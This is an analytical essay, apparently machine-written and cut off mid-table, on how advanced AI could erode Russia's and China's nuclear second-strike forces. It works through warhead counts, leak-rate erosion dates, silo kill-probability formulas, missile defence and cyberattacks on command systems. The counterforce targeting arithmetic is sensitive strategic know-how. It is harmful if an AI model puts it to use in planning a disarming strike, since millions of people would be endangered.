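# How Russian and Chinese nuclear forces differ in their vulnerability to advanced AI

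## What a retaliatory force needs, and how AI could weaken it

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Russia and China both rely on it against the United States, and for both the threat depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Each country protects that capability with its own mix of silos, missile trucks, submarines and bombers. Since the late 2010s, strategists have debated whether artificial intelligence (AI) could take that capability away by helping an attacker find hidden launchers, break into the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences that work. Because the two forces differ, AI would probably weaken them in different ways and at different speeds.

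A country deters its enemies with the nuclear weapons they could not destroy in a first strike. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a nuclear balance holds only while neither side could wipe out the other's means of retaliation by attacking first (quoted in Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019). In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains that in earlier wars a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's population, so the size of armies and economies decided who was safe. Nuclear weapons let a state devastate the population without defeating the army first. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a minuscule economy, yet its missiles make an invasion too dangerous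 to try. By the same reasoning, a country with a far better AI industry gains little power to conquer a nuclear-armed rival as long as some of the rival's weapons would survive.

To escape retaliation, an attacker would need a disarming strike, a first strike meant to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in a March 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that a single missile submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. An attack that missed one submarine could therefore fail even if it destroyed everything else. The strikes also have to land close together, because the first explosions warn the surviving forces.

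If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten launchers, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all ten is about 60 percent. With a hundred launchers, it is below 1 percent. Real failures would not be independent, which could help or hurt the attacker. A sensor network that works may expose every launcher at once, but a decoy that works against it in one place may work everywhere. The attacker could not find out beforehand which would happen. A strike of this kind links thousands of uncertain steps, as Fearon stresses, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target.

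### What protects the weapons

Land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sit either in silos or on road-mobile launchers. A silo is an underground concrete tube at a known location. It is hardened, so an attacker needs a near-direct hit, preferably with a nuclear warhead. A road-mobile launcher is a heavy vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile. It is easy to destroy but moves around, so an attacker has to know where it will be when the weapon arrives. A ballistic-missile submarine depends on concealment, since seawater blocks radar almost completely and a modern submarine makes very little noise compared with the surrounding sea. Bombers on a runway are easy to destroy and their bases are known, so they depend on taking off quickly to survive.

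A single technical advance therefore rarely defeats all four. More accurate weapons threaten silos but don't help against a submarine that nobody has found. Image recognition is useful for finding trucks, so improving it adds little against silos whose locations have been known for decades.

### Destroying the weapons

In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", and again in the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to undermine retaliation. An attacker could destroy the weapons, disable the command system that would order their use, or intercept whatever the defender launches. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, groups attacks on weapons with attacks on command and adds another approach, convincing the defender not to retaliate. That approach concerns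 bargaining more than hardware, and how a country bases its missiles matters less to it.

Among the AI tools that could help destroy the weapons, image recognition is the closest to existing already. The United States probably already collects more satellite pictures, intercepted signals and aircraft data than its analysts can read, Winter-Levy argues, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them and train software on the pictures. Software that picks out likely launchers shrinks the area an attacker must search and bombard. The smaller bombardment area matters because most unclassified models of such an attack assume that the attacker blankets the launcher's surroundings with warheads. At sea, the US Office of Naval Research set up Task Force Ocean to build oceanographic datasets and train systems that track better than people do, according to *Artificial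 Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026).

A more speculative use of AI is to combine sonar, magnetic readings, satellite radar and intercepted messages into a continuous track of every launcher and submarine. Each source alone is too faint or too patchy to locate a weapon. Edward Geist of RAND, a research organisation, has argued that the problem may be computationally intractable even for very advanced machines. Winter-Levy does not go that far. It seems safer to object simply that no computer can recover a position that no sensor recorded, or reliably tell a real position from one a defender has carefully faked. It is hard to judge from outside how much AI has already changed, and Horowitz finds it too early in militaries' adoption of AI for nuclear affairs to assess its effects empirically.

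Ordinary intelligence work using AI has failed at least once recently. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to produce an intelligence report in spring 2026. The intelligence report wrongly identified components of a nuclear weapons programme on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The military had begun preparing to intercept the ship by force, but people caught the error in time. A disarming strike would depend on many such identifications, and the attacker would have only minutes to check them.

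### Disabling command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communication links and procedures that leaders use to decide on and order a launch. The American system has more than 150 parts, including infrared satellites, ground radars, bunkers and radio links. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems already use semi-automated tools to detect and track possible launches. AI could improve how these systems process and check the data, which would help the defender.

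AI helps an attacker mainly by finding software flaws. Language models can already do this in ordinary software. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation cites Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as an example. Pimpale thinks AI could make a disarming strike realistic, but he considers it unlikely that an attacker could hack a warning system outright. He expects confusion, delay and lost confidence instead.

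Disabling a nuclear force is much harder than finding a flaw in a commercial program. States can cut nuclear networks off from outside connections, and to a significant degree they already do. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) observes that American warheads and missiles are not networked and run on fairly primitive technology. An intruder would probably need lasting access, which risks discovery, and could test its malware only on a model built from incomplete knowledge of the target. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit may not destroy them, and better software does not help an attacker get through the rock.

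Fearon points out that a disabled network would recover, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or topple the government before then. Winter-Levy likewise treats cyberattack as a way to gain time to find the weapons. On both accounts, disabling the network mostly supports the physical attack, and its value depends on how quickly the defender could otherwise move or fire its weapons.

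### Intercepting what is launched

Missile defence has to track objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within about half an hour of launch. Lalwani thinks American defences could probably stop a single ICBM but would succeed far less often against a large salvo. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might block an arsenal the size of North Korea's but would not block Russia's.

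AI might help missile defense by telling real warheads from decoys, predicting trajectories faster, and designing lighter interceptors, but these are still only hopes. The software that identifies decoys would have to learn from data about Russian and Chinese decoys, and both countries have strong reasons to hide that data or stage misleading missile tests.

Pimpale makes a more ambitious argument. He argues that a disarming strike has been out of reach because it costs too much, and he expects AI-assisted engineering to cut the cost of military hardware roughly tenfold by the mid-2030s. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends to add a weapon with what the other must spend to counter it. A defender cannot keep up if stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor. If the interceptor costs $100,000, the defender has the advantage, and a country could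 afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Cheaper hardware would also make dense constellations of radar satellites affordable, which would help an attacker find launchers on land and at sea.

Pimpale's evidence supports a smaller saving more firmly than the tenfold one. He uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which devote 28 to 48 percent of their spending to research and development and another 21 or 22 percent to administration and sales. If AI eliminated both, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. On the illustrative prices above, the interceptor would still cost more than three times as much as the missile. The rest of the tenfold saving would have to come from production. Pimpale's best example there is the star tracker, an instrument that tells a satellite which way it is pointing, which can sell for over $100,000 although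 its parts may cost a few thousand. Nobody has yet demonstrated that savings like that extend to a whole weapons system.

Even a perfect missile defense would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a supposed range of thousands of miles, and a desperate state could try to smuggle warheads into an enemy's territory.

### Erosion and the erosion date

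Erosion means the loss of confidence that enough warheads would survive an attack and reach the attacker to deter it. Galileo uses the word in much this sense in *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, where he writes that non-nuclear precision weapons are already reducing confidence in survivability. Confidence can change before the hardware does. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports on a *New York Times* review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut American nuclear decision-making from between 15 and 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This reporting is good evidence that some Chinese experts are worried, but not that the United States can find the missiles.

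A government might also make the opposite error and remain confident in its retaliatory force for some time after it no longer had good reason to be. Other countries can see a new satellite constellation go up, but not an intelligence agency installing better software to analyze the pictures it already has.

The erosion date is the first year in which the number of warheads expected to get through is too small to deter a stated attacker, given a stated alert level. This is the first year in which *N* × *L* is smaller than *T*, where *N* is the number of warheads the defender holds that year, *L* is the leak rate (the share of those warheads that survive the attack and any missile defence), and *T* is the number of arriving warheads needed to deter the attacker. Better sensors and interceptors lower *L*, while new hiding places raise it and new warheads raise *N*.

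The leak rate differs for each pair of attacker and defender, because it depends on the attacker's satellites, submarines, missiles and defences as much as on the defender's precautions. It also changes with the defender's alert level. In peacetime, most of an arsenal sits at fixed and known places, including the garrisons of mobile launchers and the home ports of submarines, as Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* Only a handful of submarines at sea are in unknown locations. A force could therefore be past its erosion date in peacetime but years away from it in a crisis, once the mobile launchers have left their garrisons and the submarines have sailed.

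The threshold *T* is a political judgment. The dominant view in academic writing is that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would gain the attacker very little, because the remaining tenth would still devastate it. This view puts *T* close to one. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that took this view seriously in a crisis might tolerate more arriving warheads, so its rival's erosion date would come sooner.

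The erosion date also depends on how confident the attacker needs to be, which an average can hide. Suppose an attack would destroy everything except, perhaps, one submarine with 100 warheads and a one-in-twenty chance of escaping. The expected number of surviving warheads is five, although in any single attack either none or all 100 would survive. Ignoring missile defence, an attacker whose threshold was an average of ten surviving warheads would count the erosion date as past. An attacker that also wanted 99 percent certainty of staying below ten would have to wait until it could destroy that submarine 99 times in 100.

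So two countries facing the same attacker, with the same AI, can become vulnerable at different dates. They start with different numbers of warheads and hold their forces at different levels of readiness, and one may be adding weapons faster than the other. They also keep their warheads in different places, so a breakthrough in finding missile trucks or tracking submarines lowers one country's leak rate more than the other's.

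Russia and China differ on all these counts. Russia has around 1,800 deployed warheads, which sit on missiles or at bomber bases. Nearly half of the warheads assigned to its long-range missiles are for submarine missiles, according to *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). China has about 620 warheads in all, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues think it stores nearly all of them apart from their launchers (*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026). It has also built about 320 new silos, far more than Russia uses, and the Pentagon expects it to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030. China starts with a smaller margin than Russia, but its margin is changing faster.

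## How arsenal size changes what survives

A first strike that destroyed 99 percent of Russia's deployed warheads would leave about 18. An equally effective strike on China would leave about six if China had mounted all its warheads on missiles beforehand, and probably none if it had not.

### The two arsenals in 2026

The most detailed public counts come from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that works from satellite pictures, official statements and old treaty data. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts Russia's stockpile at about 4,400 warheads, and the same team puts China's at about 620. The percentages below are shares of deployed warheads for Russia but of the whole stockpile for China, because FAS does not break down China's few deployed warheads by launcher type.

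| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | about 4,400 | about 620 |
| Deployed strategic warheads | about 1,796 | about 34 |
| ICBMs | 892 (50%) | 409 (66%) |
| Submarine missiles | 704 (39%) | 72 (12%) |
| Bombers | 200 (11%) | 20 (3%) |
| Intermediate-range missiles | none deployed | 100 (16%) |
| Missiles still entering service | – | 19 (3%) |

Russia's other 2,604 warheads are in storage. According to the force table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), about 810 of them are strategic, meaning they are for long-range missiles and bombers. The rest are for shorter-range weapons.

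In March 2026 US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, published a higher Russian total of about 4,600 warheads, made up of 2,600 strategic warheads and "up to 2,000" for regional use. It was the first such figure from the US government in more than three decades. FAS could easily reconcile the strategic figure with its own estimate. It raised its estimate of the shorter-range weapons to 1,794 and reads "up to" as a sign that the true number is below 2,000. The disagreement matters in Europe, but it has little effect on estimates of Russia's ability to retaliate against the United States, because most of those weapons cannot reach it.

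A more important uncertainty is how many warheads Russia has mounted on its missiles. New START, the treaty that capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 under its own counting rules, expired in February 2026, and Russia had stopped sharing data under it after September 2022. Vladimir Putin has promised to respect the limits for a year and then reconsider. If Russia began fitting its stored warheads, Kristensen and colleagues expect that loading the bombers would take hours or days, the submarines months, and the ICBMs several years.

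Even the size of China's stockpile is hard to verify. The Pentagon puts it in the low 600s, but Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists cannot reach that figure from the forces they can see unless they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Without those warheads, the total would be about 460. The Pentagon also thinks China has put missiles in more than 100 of the silos. Kristensen's team found no widespread loading in images from several satellite companies, though crews could have loaded the missiles when no commercial satellite was overhead.

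Some critics think the Pentagon's figures are too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes the then head of Strategic Command, who said in 2025 that China had outpaced every earlier American estimate. That is a fair description of recent years, but older American forecasts were too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected over 460 for 2020, more than twice what the Pentagon counted that year.

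China's 34 deployed warheads is the least certain number in the table. According to the notes to the Chinese force table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), it is based partly on American reports that some land-based missiles go to higher readiness during exercises, and partly on private remarks by US officials that patrolling submarines might carry nuclear-armed missiles. China stores the rest of its warheads, mainly to maintain political control over them. The true number of ready warheads could be close to zero, or well over 100 if the missiles in the new silos already carry them.

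### Why bombers count for little

Russia has about 60 long-range bombers of two types, the propeller-driven Tu-95 and the faster Tu-160. FAS estimates that they are assigned 586 nuclear weapons, with about 200 at two air bases and the rest in central storage. The bombers don't normally carry these weapons. Crews could load them during a crisis, but a surprise missile attack would leave half an hour or less to do so.

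Ukraine showed how exposed Russia's bombers are on June 1, 2025, when it attacked five Russian air bases with drones and destroyed seven Tu-95s, roughly a tenth of the bomber force. Satellite pictures taken since then show most of the remaining Tu-95s at a single base in the Russian Far East. They are harder for Ukrainian drones to reach there, but crowding them together makes them an easier target for American missiles.

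China assigns about 20 H-6N bombers to the nuclear mission, each with one ballistic missile. The bombers have a range of about 3,100 kilometres, so they threaten American bases in Asia but not the continental United States. In February 2026 the head of US Air Force Global Strike Command called China "a regional bomber force at best". China is developing the H-20, a stealth bomber with more than three times the range.

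Bombers make up about a ninth of Russia's deployed force but much less of what would survive a surprise attack. Neither China's bombers nor its 100 warheads for the intermediate-range DF-26 missile can reach the continental United States, which leaves 481 warheads on ICBMs and submarines.

### From warheads to dates

The number of warheads that get through is the sum, over each part of the force, of its warheads times its leak rate:

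*A* = *w*₁ × *L*₁ + *w*₂ × *L*₂ + …

Here *w*₁ might be the number of warheads on missile trucks and *L*₁ their leak rate. If we use one average leak rate *L* for all the parts, the sum becomes *N* × *L*, and a country passes its erosion date when *L* falls below *T* / *N*.

Ten warheads is a reasonable threshold *T* to try. Glaser and Fetter (2016) used it to analyse whether the United States should try to keep the ability to destroy most of China's nuclear force. Ten 200-kiloton warheads on the centres of the ten largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of the country's output. Glaser and Fetter also used a much higher threshold, 40 equivalent megatons, which would kill about a fifth of the population. Equivalent megatons measure destructive area, which grows more slowly than explosive yield, so a bomb eight times as powerful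 devastates only about four times the area.

Both of Glaser and Fetter's thresholds are for damage limitation, when an American president already expects a massive nuclear attack and must choose between the risk of suffering it in full and the certainty of retaliation by whatever weapons survive an American first strike. Deterring a president on an ordinary day takes less. Glaser and Fetter quote McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, who thought that even one hydrogen bomb on one city would be "a catastrophic blunder".

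At that threshold, Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads deter if at least 0.56 percent of them get through. China would need 1.6 percent to get through if it had readied its whole stockpile, and 29 percent if it could use only the 34 warheads that are probably ready in peacetime.

To turn leak rates into dates, suppose that better sensors, software and weapons halve the leak rate every *H* years. The number of warheads that get through then halves on the same schedule, so a force with twice as many warheads lasts exactly one halving longer. The gap between the two erosion dates is

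gap = *H* × log₂(*N*<sub>Russia</sub> / *N*<sub>China</sub>).

| Force counted | Warheads | Leak rate at which ten get through | Halvings by which it erodes before Russia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, deployed | 1,796 | 0.56% | – |
| China, 1,000 warheads, all ready | 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.8 |
| China, whole stockpile ready | 620 | 1.6% | 1.5 |
| China, only warheads that can reach the continental US | 481 | 2.1% | 1.9 |
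| China, deployed in peacetime | 34 | 29% | 5.7 |

If a halving takes five years, China's deterrent erodes about eight years before Russia's when China's forces are fully readied, and about 29 years before when they are at peacetime readiness. If faster AI progress cuts the halving time to six months, those gaps shrink to nine months and just under three years. Russia would then have little time to learn from the erosion of China's deterrent.

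The threshold does not affect the gap, as long as both countries have the same one. Lowering the threshold from ten warheads to one delays both dates by 3.3 halvings.

By this arithmetic, China gains 4.2 halvings by readying the 620 warheads it already has and only another 0.7 by building up to 1,000, so readiness can matter more than arsenal size. Sources disagree over whether China has 460 warheads or 620, but the difference is less than half a halving, which matters far less than whether the warheads are on their missiles when the attack comes.

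The threshold can also be the attacker's confidence rather than a number of warheads. China has long relied on what Wu Riqiang, a political scientist at Renmin University in Beijing, calls "first strike uncertainty", which means that no attacker can be sure of destroying everything. Wu adds in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that this uncertainty has to be high enough to deter. Suppose each warhead has a 1 percent chance of getting through, independently of the others. Against 34 warheads, the attacker has a 71 percent chance of suffering no retaliation at all. Against 620, the chance is about one in 500, and against Russia's 1,796 it is negligible. Even the peacetime force of 34 might deter a cautious attacker, who would face a 29 percent chance of losing a city, but a government convinced that war was coming anyway might accept that risk.

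### Where the arithmetic misleads

These figures illustrate how the quantities are related and are not forecasts. Their least realistic assumption is that both countries have the same leak rate. If the rates differ, the comparison depends on the ratio of *N* × *L*, not of *N* alone. A fully readied Chinese force would erode on the same date as Russia's if Chinese warheads were 2.9 times as likely to get through as Russian ones. That is quite possible, given how differently the two countries hide their missiles. China's 34 peacetime warheads would have to be 53 times as likely to get through, which is impossible if Russia's leak rate is above 2 percent.

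Even if each type of weapon were equally hard to destroy in both countries, their overall survival rates would differ because they distribute their warheads differently. Suppose an attack destroys all the silos and bombers, 99 percent of the warheads on missile trucks and 95 percent of those on submarines. Russia has 558 warheads on trucks and 704 on submarines, so about 41 survive. China, fully readied, has 188 on trucks and 72 on submarines, so only five or six survive. If instead 5 percent of the truck warheads and 1 percent of the submarine warheads survive, Russia's total falls to 35 and China's rises to ten. China therefore loses proportionally more than Russia when an attacker gets better at finding trucks, and less when it gets better at finding submarines.

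The parts of a force can also fail together. Suppose trucks, submarines and silos each have a one-in-ten chance of surviving in useful numbers. If their chances are independent, the attacker has a 73 percent chance of eliminating all three. If all three depend on one command network and survive or fail with it, the attacker's chance rises to 90 percent, even though the expected number of surviving parts is the same.

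Treating stored warheads as lost also exaggerates China's weakness. Some would survive an attack, and crews could then fit them to surviving missiles if the roads, handling equipment and enough trained people also survived. Kristensen and colleagues think an attack would more likely follow a period of rising tension, which would give China time to fit the warheads beforehand. But Glaser and Fetter point out that American intelligence could probably recognise the special rail cars and vehicles that carry the warheads under armed escort, and that a strike on a few tunnels or bridges might stop the warheads from arriving.

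RAND's estimates give a rough idea of how much the simple arithmetic exaggerates the benefit of readiness. According to Glaser and Fetter, RAND estimated that 15 to 27 Chinese warheads would survive an American strike in 2017 if China's forces were at low alert, and 41 to 72 at high alert. Raising the alert level therefore multiplied the survivors by about 2.7. In the simple arithmetic, going from 34 ready warheads to 620 multiplies the survivors by 18. If RAND's ratio still holds, readiness is worth about 1.4 halvings to China instead of 4.2. That is still twice what China would gain by growing to 1,000 warheads, but about the same as Russia's advantage in numbers.

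### Models of an American strike on China

Published models use separate estimates for each kind of weapon instead of the single leak rate. When Glaser and Fetter wrote in 2016, China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, 20 in silos and 25 on trucks. They assumed that American intelligence had found all the silos. An attack with ten submarine-launched Trident missiles or 40 land-based Minuteman missiles would then have a 55 to 95 percent chance of destroying every silo missile and at least a 90 percent chance of leaving no more than one. They also judged China's submarines of the time to be highly vulnerable, because the boats were noisy and had to sail into the open Pacific to get within range of the American mainland.

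Glaser and Fetter expected the remaining 25 trucks to survive if China dispersed them early in a crisis, hid them well, could fire from unprepared positions and could still send a launch order after an attack on its command system. If one in five missiles failed to launch, 20 would get off the ground. If the United States fired two interceptors at each warhead, and each interceptor had a 30 percent chance of hitting, 49 percent of the warheads would get past both. About ten would arrive, almost exactly the lower threshold.

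The result depends heavily on whether the attacker can find the trucks. If the United States located all 25 while they were parked, it could destroy them with as few as 25 weapons. If it caught them driving along roads, it would need 100 to 300 nuclear warheads, which it also had. Good enough detection would therefore cut the number of warheads arriving from ten to nearly none, even if neither side changed its weapons. AI seems most likely to help an attacker by improving detection.

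In 2016, Glaser and Fetter expected China to have about 100 mobile ICBMs by 2030. By 2026 it already had 132, and because some carry several warheads, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts 188 warheads for them. Under Glaser and Fetter's assumptions that every truck survives and four in five missiles work, China could now launch about 150 warheads. At the 425 kilotons the Bulletin lists for each, these would total about 85 equivalent megatons, more than twice Glaser and Fetter's upper threshold.

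China's build-up has also made the attacker's task harder. Ignoring missile defence, an attacker in 2016 had to destroy half the trucks to limit the number of arriving warheads to ten. Today it would have to destroy 93 percent of the warheads on trucks, even if no silo or submarine missile escaped. To offset this growth, an attacker would have had to halve the share of warheads that survive about every three and a half years.

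*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to assess China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. In the model, retaliation was not close to assured in any of these cases. Wu infers that China sets a very low bar for effective deterrence, since it lived with this uncertainty for decades. This history is good evidence of what Chinese leaders were willing to accept, but weaker evidence that such an uncertain ability to retaliate was enough to deter an attack, because Moscow and Washington may not have wanted to attack in those years anyway.

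*Is the Hunt Back On?*, a later paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, bases its calculations on Wu's model. It finds that the force left after a disarming American strike "remains quite small" for both China's current forces and a notional 2035 force. This is hard to reconcile with Glaser and Fetter's 2016 assumptions, which now imply 150 surviving warheads. The most likely explanation is that Glaser and Fetter assume the mobile launchers are already in the field and well hidden, whereas a disarming strike could catch many of them before they disperse. New silos would also add little to the surviving force if the attacker knew where they were and had enough accurate warheads to target them.

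Chinese opinion is divided too. ABS-CBN's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back* reports that in 2020 a retired Chinese colonel named Wang dismissed as "clearly nonsense" American assessments that only one Chinese warhead would survive a first strike and reach the United States. The RAND figures support Wang on that narrow point, since they show well over a dozen survivors even at low alert. But a retired officer speaking in public has every reason to sound confident, so Wu's academic work is the better guide to how Chinese specialists calculate.

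### Missile defence as the last filter

Missile defence targets the missiles that survive the attack and are launched. A small defence can stop only a roughly fixed number of warheads before it runs out of interceptors, however many are coming. The system that Glaser and Fetter examined had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, designed to stop a few simple missiles from North Korea or Iran. If two interceptors were fired at each warhead, and each had a 30 percent chance of hitting it, the system could engage 22 warheads and stop about 11. With four or five fired at each warhead, it could engage about ten, and would stop nearly all of them if it met its stated goal of more than 90 percent effectiveness.

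A defence that stopped 11 warheads would have halved the Chinese salvo of 2016, but it would cut today's salvo, which is 150 warheads under the same assumptions, by 7 percent. An attacker with this defence could let 21 warheads survive, instead of ten, and still have only ten arrive. Both countries' erosion dates therefore come about one halving earlier.

The defence becomes decisive against China before Russia because China runs low on surviving warheads first. At a leak rate of 3.4 percent, a fully readied China would have 21 warheads left before interception, and the defence would reduce that number to the threshold. Russia would still have 61, of which about 50 would get through. Against China's 34 peacetime warheads, an attacker with working interceptors would need to destroy only about 40 percent of them to reach the threshold.

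All this assumes that the interceptors can distinguish warheads from other objects. After a missile's engines burn out, the warhead coasts through space alongside the spent final stage, debris and any decoys, and in a vacuum they all follow similar paths. In 2012 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences thought that combining sharp radar images with the interceptors' infrared sensors was the most promising way to pick out the warhead, at least against North Korea and Iran. Glaser and Fetter doubt that this would work against China, which can build decoys that look like warheads and disguise warheads as decoys. Russia has had this option for decades. Its heavy SS-18 missile has room for 14 objects, and Kristensen and colleagues believe that it carries up to ten warheads and uses the other four places for decoys.

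China could also attack the radars that missile defences rely on. The most precise ones are near China's coast, within range of its conventional missiles. As a last resort, China could explode a nuclear warhead high above the atmosphere. A one-megaton burst at 400 kilometres would ionise a region about 440 kilometres across, and early-warning radars could not accurately track anything behind it. Glaser and Fetter conclude that China could defeat any defence that tries to hit warheads in mid-flight.

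In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger missile-defence system, now called Golden Dome. Earlier administrations had insisted that their defences were not aimed at Russia or China, but Golden Dome is explicitly meant to stop attacks by major powers. The order called for interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their engines were still burning. In May 2025 Trump said the system would cost about $175 billion and promised that it would be working before his term ends in January 2029.

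Hitting a missile during launch largely avoids the decoy problem, because the missile has not yet released any decoys. But interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any moment only a small fraction of them are close enough to reach a particular launch area in time. The defence must therefore put many interceptors in orbit for each missile it hopes to stop, and a country can overwhelm the few within range by firing dozens of missiles at once.

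Orbital interceptors would also change the comparison between the two countries, because destroying a missile during launch destroys every warhead on it. Russia's ICBMs carry an average of almost three deployed warheads each, while China's carry between one and two. Russia has about 500 long-range missiles, counting only submarines that have warheads assigned to them, and China has about 380 if the Pentagon is right about its silos. The interceptors would therefore face only about a third more missiles from Russia than from China, even though Russia's missiles carry more than three times as many warheads in total.

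## Missile silos: few and heavily loaded in Russia, many and lightly loaded in China

Satellites can photograph a missile silo from the day digging starts. Kristensen and Korda (2021), in *China's nuclear missile silo expansion*, published commercial satellite images of hundreds of new silos under construction, many beneath inflatable domes. Geist (2021) pointed out in *China's missile silos don't require new arms race* that the sites closely resembled known silos, although Chinese commentators had suggested they were wind farms. Most of Russia's silo fields date from Soviet times, and American inspectors visited its missile bases under New START.

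An attacker already knows where the silos are, so their survival depends on other factors. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985) lists the accuracy and yield of the attacking warheads, the hardness and number of the silos, and whether the defender launches its missiles before the warheads arrive. A warhead that could destroy a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch (psi), about 20 times normal air pressure, would probably fail against one hardened to 2,000 psi. Launching before impact would save the missiles however accurate the attacker was, so the calculations here assume that they stay in their silos.

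### The chance of destroying one silo

Analysts have used the same short formula since the 1970s:

*P* = 1 − 0.5<sup>(*R*/*C*)²</sup>

*P* is the single-shot kill probability, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo. *R* is the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the silo. It grows with the warhead's yield and shrinks with the silo's hardness. *C* is the circular error probable, the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. If *R* equals *C*, *P* is 50 percent.

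Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, puts the hardest Russian and Chinese silos at about 1,500 psi. Snyder gives an 89 percent probability that a 90-kiloton American submarine warhead with a circular error probable of 90 metres would destroy such a silo. That implies a lethal radius of about 160 metres, since the silo's chance of surviving is then 0.5^((160/90)²), or about 0.11.

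Accuracy matters much more than yield, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. Halving the typical miss distance has the same effect as making the warhead eight times as powerful. In this example, halving it would raise the kill probability from 89 percent to more than 99.9 percent, while doubling it would lower the probability to 42 percent.

Most of the gain from accuracy came before modern AI. According to a Belfer Center summary of research on nuclear targeting, a submarine-launched warhead once had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo and now has about a 90 percent chance. If warhead yield and silo hardness are held constant, that increase requires the typical miss distance to shrink about fivefold. Better guidance software could still add up to about 10 percentage points, far less than the roughly 80 already gained.

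Attackers traditionally plan on two warheads per silo, partly because some missiles fail. If neither missile fails and one warhead's result doesn't affect the other's, the silo in Snyder's example survives 1.2 percent of the time. If one missile in ten fails, each warhead's chance of destroying the silo drops to 80 percent, and the silo survives both about 4 percent of the time. Perfect accuracy would lower that to 1 percent. Lowering it further would require more reliable missiles or a third warhead.

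Real warheads may not fail independently. Leitenberg's list of constraints includes bias, a systematic error that makes every warhead miss in the same direction, and fratricide, in which the blast and debris from one explosion destroy the next warhead to arrive. Leitenberg thought that most published estimates of a Soviet attack on American silos greatly exaggerated the losses because they left out such problems. Soil also affects the outcome. According to Snyder, the US Defense Intelligence Agency uses a more complicated damage curve, which gives a silo some chance of surviving inside the lethal radius and some chance of failing outside it. AI could help an attacker simulate these effects, but it could not help the attacker rehearse the strike.

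### How each country fills its silos

Russia's roughly 126 silo-based missiles can carry about 534 warheads. About 40 are old, heavy SS-18s, which can carry up to 400 of those warheads. The other 86 can carry the remaining 134. They are mostly Yars missiles, with up to three warheads each, and single-warhead Topol-Ms.

The SS-18s probably carry less than a full load. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia took some warheads off them to stay within New START. Russia's land-based missiles can carry 1,092 warheads but have about 892 deployed. If all of the roughly 200 undeployed warheads came off the SS-18s, each would carry five instead of ten.

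The Russian force has long been concentrated this way. Leitenberg noted in 1985 that the Soviet Union kept a larger share of its multiple-warhead missiles on land than the United States did, so it would lose proportionally more in an American first strike. Current plans will not change this much. The Sarmat, the delayed successor to the SS-18, will probably carry a similar load, and using Yars missiles to replace the 60 Topol-Ms that Russia originally put in silos would add as many as 120 warheads without adding a silo.

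China, by contrast, has many silos, each lightly loaded. Its three new fields have 120, 110 and 90 silos, and each field covers roughly 800 to 1,100 square kilometres. The silos are about three kilometres apart, and in the two largest fields they form an almost perfect triangular grid. At that spacing, an attacker would have to target each silo separately. By the blast formula that Snyder uses, a bomb exploding halfway between two neighbouring silos would need a yield of about 50 megatons to destroy both.

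China is also expanding its older force of DF-5s, large liquid-fuelled missiles, from 18 silos to 48. About two-thirds of the existing DF-5s can carry several warheads. Kristensen and colleagues assume one warhead per missile in the new fields, but Schneider argues that the silo-based DF-31BJ may carry several. China could not at present put three warheads in each of the 320 silos, because that would require 960, more than its whole stockpile.

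| | Russia | China |
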